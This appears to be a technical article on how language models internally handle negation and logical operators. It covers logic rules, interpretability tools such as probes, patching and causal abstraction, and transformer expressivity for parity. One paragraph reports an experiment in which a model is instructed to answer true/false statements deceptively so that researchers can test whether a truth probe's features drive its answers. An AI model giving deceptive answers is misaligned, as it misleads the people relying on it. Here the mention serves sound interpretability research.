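# How Language Models Represent Negation and Logical Operators Internally

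## Logical operators, inference rules and the inside of a language model

A logical operator is a word or symbol, such as "not", "and", "or" or "if", that builds a new statement out of others. Adding "not" to "Paris is in France" gives "Paris is not in France", which shares almost every word with the original but has the opposite truth value. A large language model, a program that learns from text to predict the next word, runs both sentences through the same fixed sequence of calculations. To process the second sentence correctly, some part of those calculations has to detect the "not", determine what it applies to, and reverse the result that "Paris" and "France" would otherwise produce. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, have been trying to find that part and learn whether it resembles a rule of logic or reaches the same answers by other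 means.

### What the operators mean

Logicians have two standard ways to define an operator. One is by its truth function, a rule that determines the truth value of a compound statement from the truth values of its parts. A truth table shows the result for each combination of those values. The symbols ¬, ∧, ∨ and → stand for "not", "and", "or" and "if … then".

| A | B | ¬A | A ∧ B | A ∨ B | A → B |
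|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | false | true | false |
| false | true | true | false | true | true |
| false | false | true | false | false | true |

English fits the table only roughly. The table's "or" is inclusive, so it allows both parts to be true, but a parent who offers a child the toy robot or the toy truck usually means only one of them. "If" fits worst. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Logic* gives two examples set in 2004, when George W. Bush, a Republican, was president of the United States. "If Bob Dole is president, then the president is a Republican" sounds true, and the same sentence about Al Gore, a Democrat, sounds false. Both are true according to the table, because each has a false first part and a true second part. A model trained on ordinary English could therefore handle "if" quite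 well without matching the table's last column.

The other way describes an operator by the inferences it allows. The logicians Gerhard Gentzen and Stanisław Jaśkowski independently developed natural deduction, and both published their work in 1934. Natural deduction typically gives each operator an introduction rule, for inferring a statement that contains the operator, and an elimination rule, for inferring something from such a statement. Below, "A ⊢ B" means that B follows from A, Γ stands for any other premises in use, and ⊥ stands for a contradiction.

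| Rule | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| And-introduction | From A together with B, infer "A and B" | A, B ⊢ A ∧ B |
| And-elimination | From "A and B", infer either part | A ∧ B ⊢ A; A ∧ B ⊢ B |
| Or-introduction | From either part, infer "A or B" | A ⊢ A ∨ B; B ⊢ A ∨ B |
| Or-elimination | From "A or B", infer C if C follows from A and also from B | If Γ, A ⊢ C and Γ, B ⊢ C, then Γ, A ∨ B ⊢ C |
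| If-introduction | If B follows on the assumption A, infer "if A then B" | If Γ, A ⊢ B, then Γ ⊢ A → B |
| If-elimination | From "if A then B" together with A, infer B | A → B, A ⊢ B |
| Not-introduction | If the assumption A leads to a contradiction, infer "not A" | If Γ, A ⊢ ⊥, then Γ ⊢ ¬A |
| Not-elimination | From A together with "not A", infer a contradiction | A, ¬A ⊢ ⊥ |
| Double negation elimination | From "not not A", infer A | ¬¬A ⊢ A |

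The wording of not-elimination follows Harvey Mudd College's course page *Natural Deduction*, which has a separate rule that anything follows from ⊥. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Deduction Systems in Logic* (2021) combines the two rules into one.

Or-elimination, if-introduction and not-introduction all involve making a temporary assumption and dropping it once the conclusion no longer depends on it. Logicians call this discharging the assumption. For a short example proof, let A be "Paris is in Japan" and B be "Paris is in Asia". The premises are "if A then B" and "not B".

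1. A → B (premise)
2. ¬B (premise)
3. A (assumption)
4. B (from 1 and 3, by if-elimination)
5. ⊥ (from 2 and 4, by not-elimination)
6. ¬A (from 3 to 5, by not-introduction, which discharges line 3)

Nobody has to believe line 3. It does its work and goes, and "Paris is not in Japan" rests on the two premises alone.

A related proof starts by assuming "not A", derives a contradiction and concludes A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Natural Deduction Systems in Logic* recommends a separate name for it, Indirect Proof, because it removes a negation, whereas not-introduction adds one. Not-introduction alone would give only "not not A", and double negation elimination then gives A. That last step is valid in classical logic but not in intuitionistic logic, a weaker system in which "A or not A" does not hold for every A.

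Gentzen remarked that the introduction rules are like definitions of the operators and that the elimination rules are consequences of those definitions. For example, the introduction rule for "and" lists exactly what must hold for the conjunction to hold. If he was right, a system that can draw consequences from negated statements but can never derive one by reasoning from an assumption lacks the rule that defines "not".

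The truth table also settles the Japan example, without any assumption. "If A then B" and "not B" are both true only in the bottom row, where A is false. The rules and the table agree because the statements one can derive from no premises by the classical rules are exactly those that are true in every row of their truth tables. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Logic* (2023) sets out this result, called the completeness theorem. So a correct answer doesn't show which procedure a model used, or rule out something cruder, such as a memory that "Paris" and "Japan" rarely go together.

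### From tokens to a prediction

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Paris is not in France" becomes "Paris", "is", "not", "in" and "France". The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its place in the sequence. A stack of layers then updates the vector at every position.

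The running vector at each position is the residual stream. Layers never overwrite it; they read it and add to it. If h is the stream as it enters a layer, the layer computes

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and passes h″ on. (The formulas leave out a rescaling step.) The attention part consists of several attention heads, which move information between positions. A head compares a "query" vector from one position with "key" vectors from that position and the ones before it, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and uses the weights to mix "value" vectors into the stream. The MLP, short for multi-layer perceptron, works on one position at a time and transforms what it finds there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe the result as a running sum: the original token vectors plus everything that every component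 has written since.

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) explains that information in these models flows only forward. The vectors at "Paris" and "is" are therefore identical in the two sentences, in every layer, because they come before "not". The vector at "not" can never contain information from "France", so the model has to combine the two at "France" or later. For instance, a head at "France" might fetch information from "not", and an MLP might then merge it with what is already there.

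To predict the next word, the model multiplies the final vector at the last position by an "unembedding" matrix. This gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, which a standard formula converts into a probability. After "Paris is not in", the model scores "France", "Germany" and every other token. If the prompt gives the whole sentence and asks whether it is true or false, a researcher can compare the logits of "True" and "False".

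Adding up the contributions of individual words works better for some prompts than others. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two prompts. In "The Colosseum is in the country of", the words "Colosseum" and "country" can each make "Italy" more likely on their own, and their effects add up. In "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", the word "not" helps only in combination with the word it negates, because it can apply to any concept. Given a right and a wrong answer to choose between, six open-weight models (models whose internal numbers anyone can download) preferred the right one on 92% to 97% of the prompts without "not" but on only 45% to 58% of the prompts with it, about what guessing would give. Inserting "not" still shifted the preference in the right direction in 95% to 98% of the pairs, so the word did have an effect inside the models,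 but it was often too weak to change the answer.

### Information present and information used

Because a model's output can differ from what it represents internally, researchers also examine its internal vectors. The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to read a property off those vectors. In the method Levinstein and Herrmann describe for truth, researchers collect statements with known truth values, run each through the model, and take the vector near the end of the sentence from a late layer. They then train the probe to predict "true" or "false" from that vector alone. They use a vector near the end because earlier ones can't carry information about the words that follow. The simplest probes take a weighted sum of the vector's entries, so the weights define a direction in the model's vector space. A truth direction is one along which true and false statements separate.

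A successful probe shows that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. Later layers may ignore what the probe finds, or the probe may have learned something that only correlates with truth in the training examples. A flexible enough probe can even fit noise, so the standard check is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and see how much worse it does. Passing this check still doesn't show that the model uses the information. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), for example, a probe on the last layer recovered the right answer in 74% of trials where the model had just given a wrong one, compared with about 2% by chance.

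Only an intervention can show whether a model uses the information a probe finds. In ablation, researchers switch off a component, which can be a whole attention head or a single direction, and see how the model's answers change. Amnesic probing, for example, subtracts from each vector the part that lies along the probe's direction. If the answers get worse, the model was probably relying on the removed information, although the subtraction is seldom precise and can damage other information too. If nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret, as Barez and colleagues caution, because the model may hold a second copy elsewhere.

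Activation patching is more specific. It replaces an internal vector from one input with the vector from another. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes the usual form, which replaces a component's output on a "clean" prompt with its output on a counterfactual one. For example, a model may correctly answer "False" to "Paris is not in France". If replacing one head's output at "France" with its output from the run on "Paris is in France" changes the answer to "True", the original output carried something about the negation that the rest of the model needed. An interchange intervention makes the same kind of swap and compares the result with what a proposed algorithm predicts. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) cites earlier work by Zhang and Nanda in which patching results varied substantially with the method and the measure of success.

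Two other tools, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, help to read the vectors. The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to a vector from a middle layer, as if the model stopped there, to rank possible next words. It can show at what depth an answer emerges. But middle layers may not store information in the format used at the output, and a highly ranked word may play no part in the computation. The Jacobian lens, a 2026 successor, first estimates how changes at a given layer affect the final layer, averaged over many prompts. It seems to work best in the middle layers. Both lenses read out single tokens, which is awkward for negation because a phrase like "not in France" has no token of its own.

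A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to rewrite an internal vector as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of thousands. Many features switch on for a recognisable kind of text, so researchers can name them. But some features never switch on, some duplicate each other, and a second training run can yield a different set. A feature named "negation" therefore still needs to be tested, as does a direction found by a probe.

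In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) combined several of these tools. They took a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small Google model, and gave the model affirmative and negated statements with instructions to answer deceptively. They sorted SAE features by whether the probe weighted them heavily and whether the model's True/False answer was sensitive to them. Few features met both criteria. Removing 16 such features flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing an equal number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. When the researchers chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the contrast weakened to 12% against 8.5%. Nearly all the flips went from "True" to "False", whichever was correct, so the shared features look more like a push toward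 "True" than like the model's whole judgement of the statement.

A model can also use information that probes barely detect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) concerns image models that count objects. Patching at some positions in the middle layers flipped the count, even though probes could recover little about it there. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the information.

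Even a successful intervention leaves much unknown about how a model handles logic. Suppose that patching one attention head reliably turns "False" into "True" on negated statements. The head matters, but it might be reversing a truth value, as in the truth table for "not", or just weakening the link between "Paris" and "France". Not-introduction would require more than either, because the model would have to make an assumption, derive a contradiction from it and then drop the assumption. No experiment can determine whether a model does anything that corresponds to these rules, or only produces the answers they would give, until someone defines what would correspond to a rule in a network of added vectors.

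## What would count as implementing an inference rule

Definitions of implementing an inference rule can be more or less strict. The weakest requires only that the network give the same answer as the rule in every test case. A stronger definition requires a single internal state to be a common cause of all inferences of the same form. A still stronger one requires the network's parts to affect one another as the steps of a particular algorithm do. Three toy networks show how much these requirements differ.

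### Three networks that compute "not"

The four statements "Paris is in France", "Paris is in Europe", "Paris is in Japan" and "Paris is in Asia" are atomic, meaning they contain no operator. Each can appear with or without "not", which makes eight true-or-false questions.

The lookup table has eight hidden units, one for each question. Exactly one unit switches on at a time, and its connection to the output pushes the answer toward "true" or "false".

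The sign-flip network has two hidden units. One encodes the truth value of the embedded statement (the statement without its negation) as +1 for true and −1 for false. The other encodes polarity as +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The output is the product of the two units. For "Paris is not in Japan", both units are −1, so the output is +1, or "true".

The derivation network stores premises instead of a truth value for each statement:

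- Paris is in France.
- If Paris is in France, it is in Europe.
- If Paris is in Japan, it is in Asia.
- If Paris is in Asia, it is not in Europe.

To answer a question about a statement X, the network first applies if-elimination to the premises. If this produces X, the network records X. Otherwise, it adds X as an assumption and continues. If a contradiction appears, a special unit switches on, and the network clears the assumption and records "not X". When X is "in Japan", the assumption leads to "in Asia" and then to "not in Europe", which contradicts the "in Europe" that follows from the premises. The network therefore records "not in Japan", and a last step compares this with the question.

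All three networks get all eight questions right, so agreement can't separate them.

### One cause behind many answers

Gareth Evans (1981) dealt with the same problem in people in *Reply*, an essay on what speakers tacitly know about their language. His example is a language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine to form a hundred sentences. One theory of its meanings has an axiom for each sentence, while another has an axiom for each name and predicate, plus one for combining them. Both theories assign the same meanings to all hundred sentences, so a speaker's understanding of those sentences fits both equally well. Evans proposed that a speaker tacitly knows the second theory if they have a separate disposition for each word, with a single underlying state that is active whenever that word occurs. The way a speaker learns or forgets words can then be evidence for one theory over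 the other. For example, a speaker with such states who forgets one name stops understanding all ten sentences that contain it.

On this view, as Wright (1986) puts it, the form of the theory must be sensitive to the causal structure of the states that make up the dispositions. Martin Davies later turned this into a requirement that where derivations in the theory share an axiom, the explanations of the speaker's corresponding judgements must share a cause.

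The toy networks differ in whether their answers about negated statements have a common cause. If the lookup table's unit for "Paris is not in Japan" breaks, the table still gets the other three negated statements right. If the sign-flip network's polarity unit sticks at +1, the network gets all four wrong. To learn "Paris is in Texas" and its negation, the sign-flip network needs one new truth value, whereas the table needs two new units. The derivation network's uses of not-introduction also have a common cause, its contradiction unit. Without that unit, the network can't answer anything about Japan or Asia, though it still answers correctly about France and Europe.

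But a shared state that affects all of a model's answers may do very little of the inference. For example, if an attention head only carried the word "not" to the end of the sentence, every answer to a negated statement would still depend on it, and disabling it would disrupt them all. To learn what the shared state does, researchers have to change its value and check whether the answer changes as the rule requires.

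### Matching an algorithm under intervention

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, set out a procedure for this, using the interchange interventions that researchers had tried on negation a year earlier. Their introductory example is a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it first computes x + y, stores the sum at some location L, and then adds z. On the input (1, 2, 3) the network outputs 6. Now replace the vector at L with the one from a run on (4, 5, 6). If L really holds the sum of the first two numbers, the output should become 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. In general, for an algorithm A with an intermediate variable V, a network N, a base input b and a source input s, the test is whether

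A(b, with V taken from s) = N(b, with L taken from s).

Interchange intervention accuracy, or interchange accuracy for short, is the percentage of such swaps in which the algorithm and the network agree. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) regard an algorithm that scores 100% as a faithful explanation of the network's behaviour, but only for the interventions performed.

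The theory behind the test is causal abstraction. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state its central condition with two translations: τ turns states of the network into states of the algorithm, and ω turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. For every permitted intervention i,

τ(Run(Nᵢ)) = Run(A_ω(i)).

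Changing the network, running it and translating the result into the algorithm's terms must give the same result as translating the change, applying it to the algorithm and running that. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this requirement doesn't determine where in the network each variable is. Constructive abstraction does, because it assigns each variable its own separate part of the network.

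The sign-flip algorithm finds the truth value of the embedded statement and the polarity, then multiplies them. Take "Paris is not in France" as the base and "Paris is in Japan" as the source. With the truth value from the source and the polarity from the base, the algorithm gives −1 × −1, or "true". Copying the truth-value unit's value from the source to the base in the sign-flip network also gives "true". The network matches the algorithm for all 64 pairings of a base with a source.

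The lookup table has no such unit. Swapping its whole hidden layer produces the source's answer, which is right in 32 of the 64 cases. Swapping only some units, or any linear mixture of them, can raise the score to at most 48. The table's output is a sum, so a given change in the hidden layer shifts it by the same amount whatever the base question was. But a change of truth value should push the answer in opposite directions depending on whether the question contains "not".

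The derivation network also matches the sign-flip algorithm on these eight questions, because its record of "X" or "not X" works just like the truth-value unit. But it matches a richer algorithm too, one that includes an assumption and a contradiction. For example, replacing the state of its contradiction unit during the Japan question with the state from the France question, where no contradiction arises, leaves it unable to conclude "not in Japan". The sign-flip network has no corresponding state to replace. Comparing structure can therefore distinguish the two networks, but only if researchers test the richer algorithm. Such ambiguity isn't limited to toy networks. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) shows that many algorithms can align with the same network.

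### Mappings that match too much

Trained networks rarely store a variable in dedicated units, so researchers usually rotate the vector space and look for the variable along the new axes. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the rotation by adjusting it until the swaps produce the results the algorithm predicts. This raises the question of how much freedom the mapping should have.

Even the lookup table passes if the mapping can be non-linear. One such mapping labels each of the table's eight units with a truth value, a polarity and a pair number, where France and Japan form one pair and Europe and Asia the other. Changing the truth value of "Paris is not in France" then means switching off its unit and switching on the one for "Paris is not in Japan". All 64 swaps succeed under this mapping, but only because the mapping supplies structure that the unchanged table still lacks.

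Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a general version in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Any algorithm for a task matches a network perfectly under some mapping, provided that the network solves the task, loses no information about its input from layer to layer, can produce every output from every layer and has room for the algorithm's steps. They also found such mappings in practice. Their language task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. Flexible mappings reached 100% interchange accuracy on untrained models with random weights. Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar worry in philosophy decades ago, arguing that on a loose enough notion of implementation, nearly any physical system implements nearly any computation.

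Allowing only linear mappings removes this problem, and in the same experiments linear mappings approached a perfect score only once the model had learned the task. But linear mappings can still mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a network with three hidden units that copies its input. For input x the units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 times the first plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third. The first unit has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1, only along the direction that combines the first two units equally, changes the hidden vector from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch seems to have found where the network stores the input it copies, but it works by using variation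 in the first unit to make the second nonzero, which never happens when the network runs normally.

The paper describes the same thing in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, on a similar task with names. DAS found a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to carry the position of the right name. Patching along it cut the model's preference for that name by 47%, although patching the whole layer strengthened the preference slightly. With the part that could not affect the output removed, the effect fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream held up much better under the same check, going from 141% to 127.5%. (Above 100%, the model on average prefers the wrong name.)

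Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". They note that patching along the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers, which would not count as a finding by the standard of interchange accuracy. They also show that the check would reject the third unit of the toy network, which everybody agrees the network uses to compute its output. Patching that unit from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 once the ineffective part of its direction is removed. This counts against the check as a general definition of an illusion, but it doesn't explain away the contrast between the two directions in GPT-2.

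The newest results strengthen the worry about linear mappings. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained mappings only slightly more flexible than a rotation. These made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural, which no competent model of English would compute. The mapping had combined a direction that distinguishes men from women with an unrelated one that shifts the verb. The team found a similar "feature" for carrying the one in two-digit sums, a more plausible hypothesis. Removing the two dimensions it used lowered the model's addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This suggests the model didn't rely on them, although a backup elsewhere in the model could also explain the small drop.

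A model could imitate "not" without implementing negation. If a direction that separates negated from affirmative statements were connected to one that pushes the answer toward "False", the model would handle negation correctly whenever the embedded statement is true. It would fail when the embedded statement is false, because "not" should then turn "False" into "True". A test of negation should therefore include both true and false embedded statements and report the results separately.

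In reply to the triviality theorem, Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements an algorithm whenever some mapping, however contrived, makes the two match. Such a match gives control over the network, at least in principle, but they deny that every match explains much. Researchers want to predict what a network will do with inputs they haven't tried, and a mapping that doesn't reflect how the network works won't help them do that. So Geiger and colleagues ask for restricted mappings and for generalization to new cases.

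I think the second demand is the more useful of the two, because researchers can test it without first settling how networks encode information.

In the sign-flip network, a mapping fitted to statements about France, Europe and Japan will also work for Asia, because the same two units handle every statement. A mapping fitted to the relabelled table won't, because the first three statements don't determine which units to switch for the fourth. Sutter and Minder's flexible mappings failed in the same way when the test sentences used names absent from training.

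A model can also get a perfect score while using something closer to a lookup table than a rule. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced DAS, reports perfect matches for two variables: whether two objects are the same, and whether one word entails another. The representation of entailment split into representations of the individual words, but the representation of sameness did not split.

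### Why a truth function is not yet a rule

A network that passes all of these tests for the sign flip computes the truth function of "not". It may still not implement the inference rules for "not", which apply even when nobody knows which statements are true.

The toy networks respond differently when Paris is moved from France to Japan. In the derivation network, replacing the premise "Paris is in France" with "Paris is in Japan" reverses all eight answers. Paris is now in Asia, therefore not in Europe, and therefore not in France, because being in France would put it in Europe. The corresponding change in the sign-flip network is to mark France false and Japan true. That network then answers that Paris is in Japan, in Europe and not in Asia. Its "not" still works correctly, because a truth function operates on whatever values it receives.

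Or-elimination also differs from the truth function for "or". A person who knows that a conference is in Lyon or Nice can conclude that it is in France without knowing which city it is in. Computing the truth function requires the truth values of both parts, which the person doesn't have. To apply or-elimination, the person supposes each city in turn and concludes in both cases that the conference is in France.

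A network that does this needs to hold a statement without asserting it, keep track of which conclusions depend on the assumption, and discharge the assumption afterwards. Researchers can test for each of these. Removing the assumption halfway through the Japan proof should prevent the conclusion "not in Japan", but removing it after the discharge should make no difference. If the network is then asked whether Paris is in Asia, it should still answer "false", because answering "true" would mean it was still treating the supposition as true.

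Correct answers to questions with new premises aren't enough to establish any of this. A network could check all 16 combinations of truth values for the four statements, discard those that violate a premise and get the answer from the rest. It would reverse its answers just as the derivation network does, without making an assumption. This is a good way to reason, but it uses truth tables rather than the introduction and elimination rules.

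Some philosophers require more than any of these criteria do. They hold that a thinker infers a conclusion only if the thinker takes the premises to support it.

### Acting on the content in scope

Asher and Bhar (2024), in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, argue that language models fall short even of the truth function. In a transformer, they observe, attention treats "not" like any other token: it contributes a vector to a weighted sum. A logical operator should instead act on the content in its scope, the part of the sentence to which it applies. If a model gives that content φ the probability P(φ), then negation should turn it into

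P(¬φ) = 1 − P(φ).

Their proof that models must violate this starts from the fact that a language model spreads its probability over strings of words, so the probabilities of all strings of a given length add up to one. If any string other than φ and "not φ" has some probability, the probabilities of those two strings must add up to less than one. But the probabilities that φ is true and that it is false add up to exactly one. Each logical truth should also have probability one, but there are many of them and they can't all have it.

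The proof is sound as far as it goes, but it compares the probability that a model will write "Paris is in France" with the model's estimate of whether Paris is in France, and these are different quantities. A speaker who rarely mentions Paris isn't incoherent for that reason. A model could represent truth values internally and reverse them correctly while its string probabilities behaved as the proof requires.

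Asher and Bhar's remedy does show what acting on content involves. It takes the model's probabilities for the affirmative sentence and applies the formula outside the model. If the model assigns Paris 0.8, Toulouse 0.15 and Marseille 0.05 as the capital of France, the values for "The capital of France is not" become 0.2, 0.85 and 0.95. These no longer add up to one, so they can't be ordinary next-word probabilities. RoBERTa-large, an older model that fills in blanks, had given the same completion with and without "not" on 32 of 51 prompts, and the method removed all 32 matches. With Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model from 2023, accuracy on one set of inference problems with negation rose from 43% to 72%.

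On another set, with correct labels supplied for the affirmative cases, the method scored 85% when it treated every "not" as applying to the whole sentence and 94% when it accounted for each one's actual scope.

In effect, the method attaches the sign-flip network to a language model from outside, using probabilities instead of truth values. The gains show that these models weren't reliably doing this themselves, but not that a transformer can't. Asher and Bhar's argument about tokens rests on the weighted sum inside an attention head and leaves out the MLPs, which could do the combining.

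## What a transformer can compute in one pass

An MLP with very few units can do the combining that Asher and Bhar's argument leaves out. Suppose a number in the residual stream represents a statement's truth value, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Then "not" turns x into 1 − x, "and" returns the smaller of two such numbers, and "or" returns the larger. Chiang, Cholak and Pillay (2023), in *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders*, built these gates into transformer layers as part of a proof. They set the weights by hand, so the result shows that a transformer can compute these operations, but not that any trained model does.

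### Gates for the operators

The MLPs in the construction use units that compute ReLU(z), which equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. To turn x into 1 − x in the residual stream, an MLP has to add 1 − 2x. One unit is enough, because ReLU(x) equals x when x is 0 or 1. For "and", the MLP can add −ReLU(y − x) to y, which gives the smaller of x and y. For "or", it can add ReLU(x − y) to y, which gives the larger. "If A then B" is the larger of 1 − x and y.

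A transformer can also compute "and" by applying a threshold to a sum. In *Is logical analysis performed by transformers taking place in self-attention*, Shin and Matzinger (2025) use ReLU(x + y − 1), which is positive only if both inputs are 1. In their example, the task is to determine whether the first two, middle two or last two of six inputs are both 1. For the input (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0), the sums of the three pairs are 2, 1 and 0. Subtracting 1 from each and applying ReLU gives 1, 0 and 0. These add up to 1, which reaches the threshold for "or", so the answer is yes.

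| x | y | "Not x": 1 − x | "And" as minimum: y − ReLU(y − x) | "And" as threshold: ReLU(x + y − 1) | "Or" as maximum: y + ReLU(x − y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two versions of "and" differ for values between 0 and 1. Given 0.6 and 0.7, the minimum is 0.6 but the threshold version returns 0.3. Patching in such values could therefore distinguish two networks that give the same outputs when every input is exactly 0 or 1.

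An MLP can also implement the sign-flip network. ReLU units can't multiply arbitrary numbers exactly, but two of them can compute the truth function of a single "not", which multiplies a truth value s by a polarity p, each either +1 or −1. The product s × p equals ReLU(s + p) + ReLU(−s − p) − 1. For "Paris is not in Japan", s and p are both −1, so the result is 0 + 2 − 1 = 1, or "true".

These gates work only if an attention head has already brought both values to the same position. Shin and Matzinger describe this arrangement, in which attention moves the values and the gates combine them, as the traditional view, but they also built a layer by hand in which attention performs the logical operation itself.

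Chiang and colleagues handle larger statements by stacking the gates, with one layer for each level of nesting. "Not (A and (B or not C))" takes four layers, starting with "not C" and ending with the outer "not". But these weights encode one particular formula, whereas a language model gets the formula from its prompt and needs further computation to determine what each operator applies to.

Even this hand-built network encodes truth differently across its layers. Attention averages over the input, so the values it produces shrink as the input gets longer. The later layers therefore use any positive number for true and any negative number for false. A probe on those layers would find truth in a number's sign, while the number's size would partly reflect the length of the input.

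### Stacked negations

If "it is false that" is placed n times in front of "Paris is in France", double negation elimination removes the prefixes in pairs, so the result is true if n is even and false if n is odd. This version allows a shortcut, because the position of "Paris" gives the number of prefixes. Mixing in "it is true that", which doesn't change the truth value, removes the shortcut. If each "it is false that" is written as 1 and each "it is true that" as 0, the task becomes parity, which is deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s.

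Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, connected parity to iterated negation and proved two limits. The first applies to "hard" attention, where each head attends only to the position with the highest score. For any such transformer, one can fix a small share of the input, say 10%, so that the heads attend mostly to the fixed symbols and the output depends on at most a constant number of the others, however long the input is. In a long enough sentence of iterated negations, some of the unfixed prefixes therefore have no effect on the output, even though changing any one of them reverses the sentence's truth value.

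This argument doesn't apply to long conjunctions, because one false part makes the whole conjunction false. A single head can attend to a false part if there is one, and the network can then answer "false".

Real transformers use soft attention, which spreads its weight over all positions. Hahn proved that in these transformers, changing one symbol in an input of length n moves the final vector by at most an amount proportional to 1/n. The transformer might still compute parity correctly every time, but on long inputs its confidence would barely exceed 50%. Hahn's limits concern inputs of unlimited length. Hahn notes that for any maximum length, some transformer solves parity perfectly, though it may need more layers, more heads or larger weights as the maximum grows.

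Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, then constructed a two-layer soft-attention transformer that computes parity correctly at every length. For example, the prefixes "false, true, false, false, true", written as 10110 with a start marker at position 0, give n = 6 positions and k = 3 negations.

1. A head in the first layer averages over all positions and obtains k/n = 3/6.
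2. The MLP at each position i compares this with i/n, which is part of the position's encoding. It computes (1/n)·[ReLU(k − i − 1) − 2·ReLU(k − i) + ReLU(k − i + 1)], which is 1/n at position 3 and 0 everywhere else.
3. In the second layer, one head attends more to odd positions and another more to even ones. Subtracting the second head's result from the first gives a positive number if the marked position is odd.

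Position 3 is odd, so the number of negations is odd and the whole statement is false.

This network counts all the negations at once and looks up whether the total is odd. It gives the same answers as double negation elimination, but it never cancels a pair of negations. Unlike a procedure that works through the prefixes from left to right, it has no running result after each one, so an interchange intervention on "the result after the first two prefixes" would fail.

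The construction's confidence also falls as the input grows, as Hahn's result predicts. When n is even, the final score has magnitude 2·tanh(c)/n², where c sets how strongly the heads prefer odd or even positions. With c = 1, the network gives the right answer a probability of 51.1% for six positions and 50.004% for a hundred. Layer normalization, the rescaling step in each layer, can restore the confidence by stretching even a tiny difference to a standard size. But implementations add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, and with it the confidence still falls for longer inputs.

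Later work removed the more artificial assumptions. Chiang and Cholak's position encoding, i/n, requires knowing the input's length in advance. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) avoids this with three layers, but every position must attend to every other, whereas in most language models a position can attend only to itself and earlier ones. In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) give a four-layer version that works under that restriction, with ordinary soft attention and no layer normalization. They also prove that one layer cannot compute parity. Language models have far more than four layers, so the architecture allows them to handle any number of stacked negations.

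### Why training rarely finds parity

Chiang and Cholak's construction was correct on strings of up to 1,000 symbols, but they couldn't train transformers to learn parity. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain the gap with average sensitivity, which is the number of symbols in an input that would each change the output if flipped, averaged over all inputs of the same length. Parity has the highest possible average sensitivity, n, because flipping any symbol changes the output. For a conjunction of n parts, the average is 2n/2ⁿ, because a random conjunction is nearly always false and flipping one part seldom makes it true. When n is 10, the average sensitivity is 10 for parity and about 0.02 for conjunction.

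Hahn and Rofin proved that when a transformer computes a highly sensitive function, tiny random changes to its weights substantially change its answers on long enough inputs. Only a very narrow range of weights therefore works, and training has to find it by adjusting the weights in small steps to reduce error. A transformer that has learned parity for short strings will also eventually make errors on longer ones unless it matches the solution exactly.

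They tested this on small transformers with inputs of 4 to 30 symbols, training ten models for each function and length. Brittleness rose steadily with length for parity. For three less sensitive functions, it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. Some runs did learn parity, and at length 25, brittleness jumped just as the error dropped to zero, which is consistent with a narrow target.

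Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) strengthen the result in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*. The paper proves that the weight settings that compute parity at all lengths take up zero volume in the space of possible weights, so a random starting point will almost surely miss them. It calls such functions provably unlearnable. But the theorem also covers the function that returns the first symbol, and Hahn and Rofin report that transformers learn that function well. The theorem requires a fixed margin of confidence at unlimited length, which a model doesn't need in order to do well at practical lengths. A starting point that misses the right weights also doesn't by itself show that training can't move close to them.

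Both papers study transformers in which every position can attend to every other. Hahn and Rofin leave open whether transformers whose positions cannot attend to later ones have different limits.

### Formulas nested to any depth

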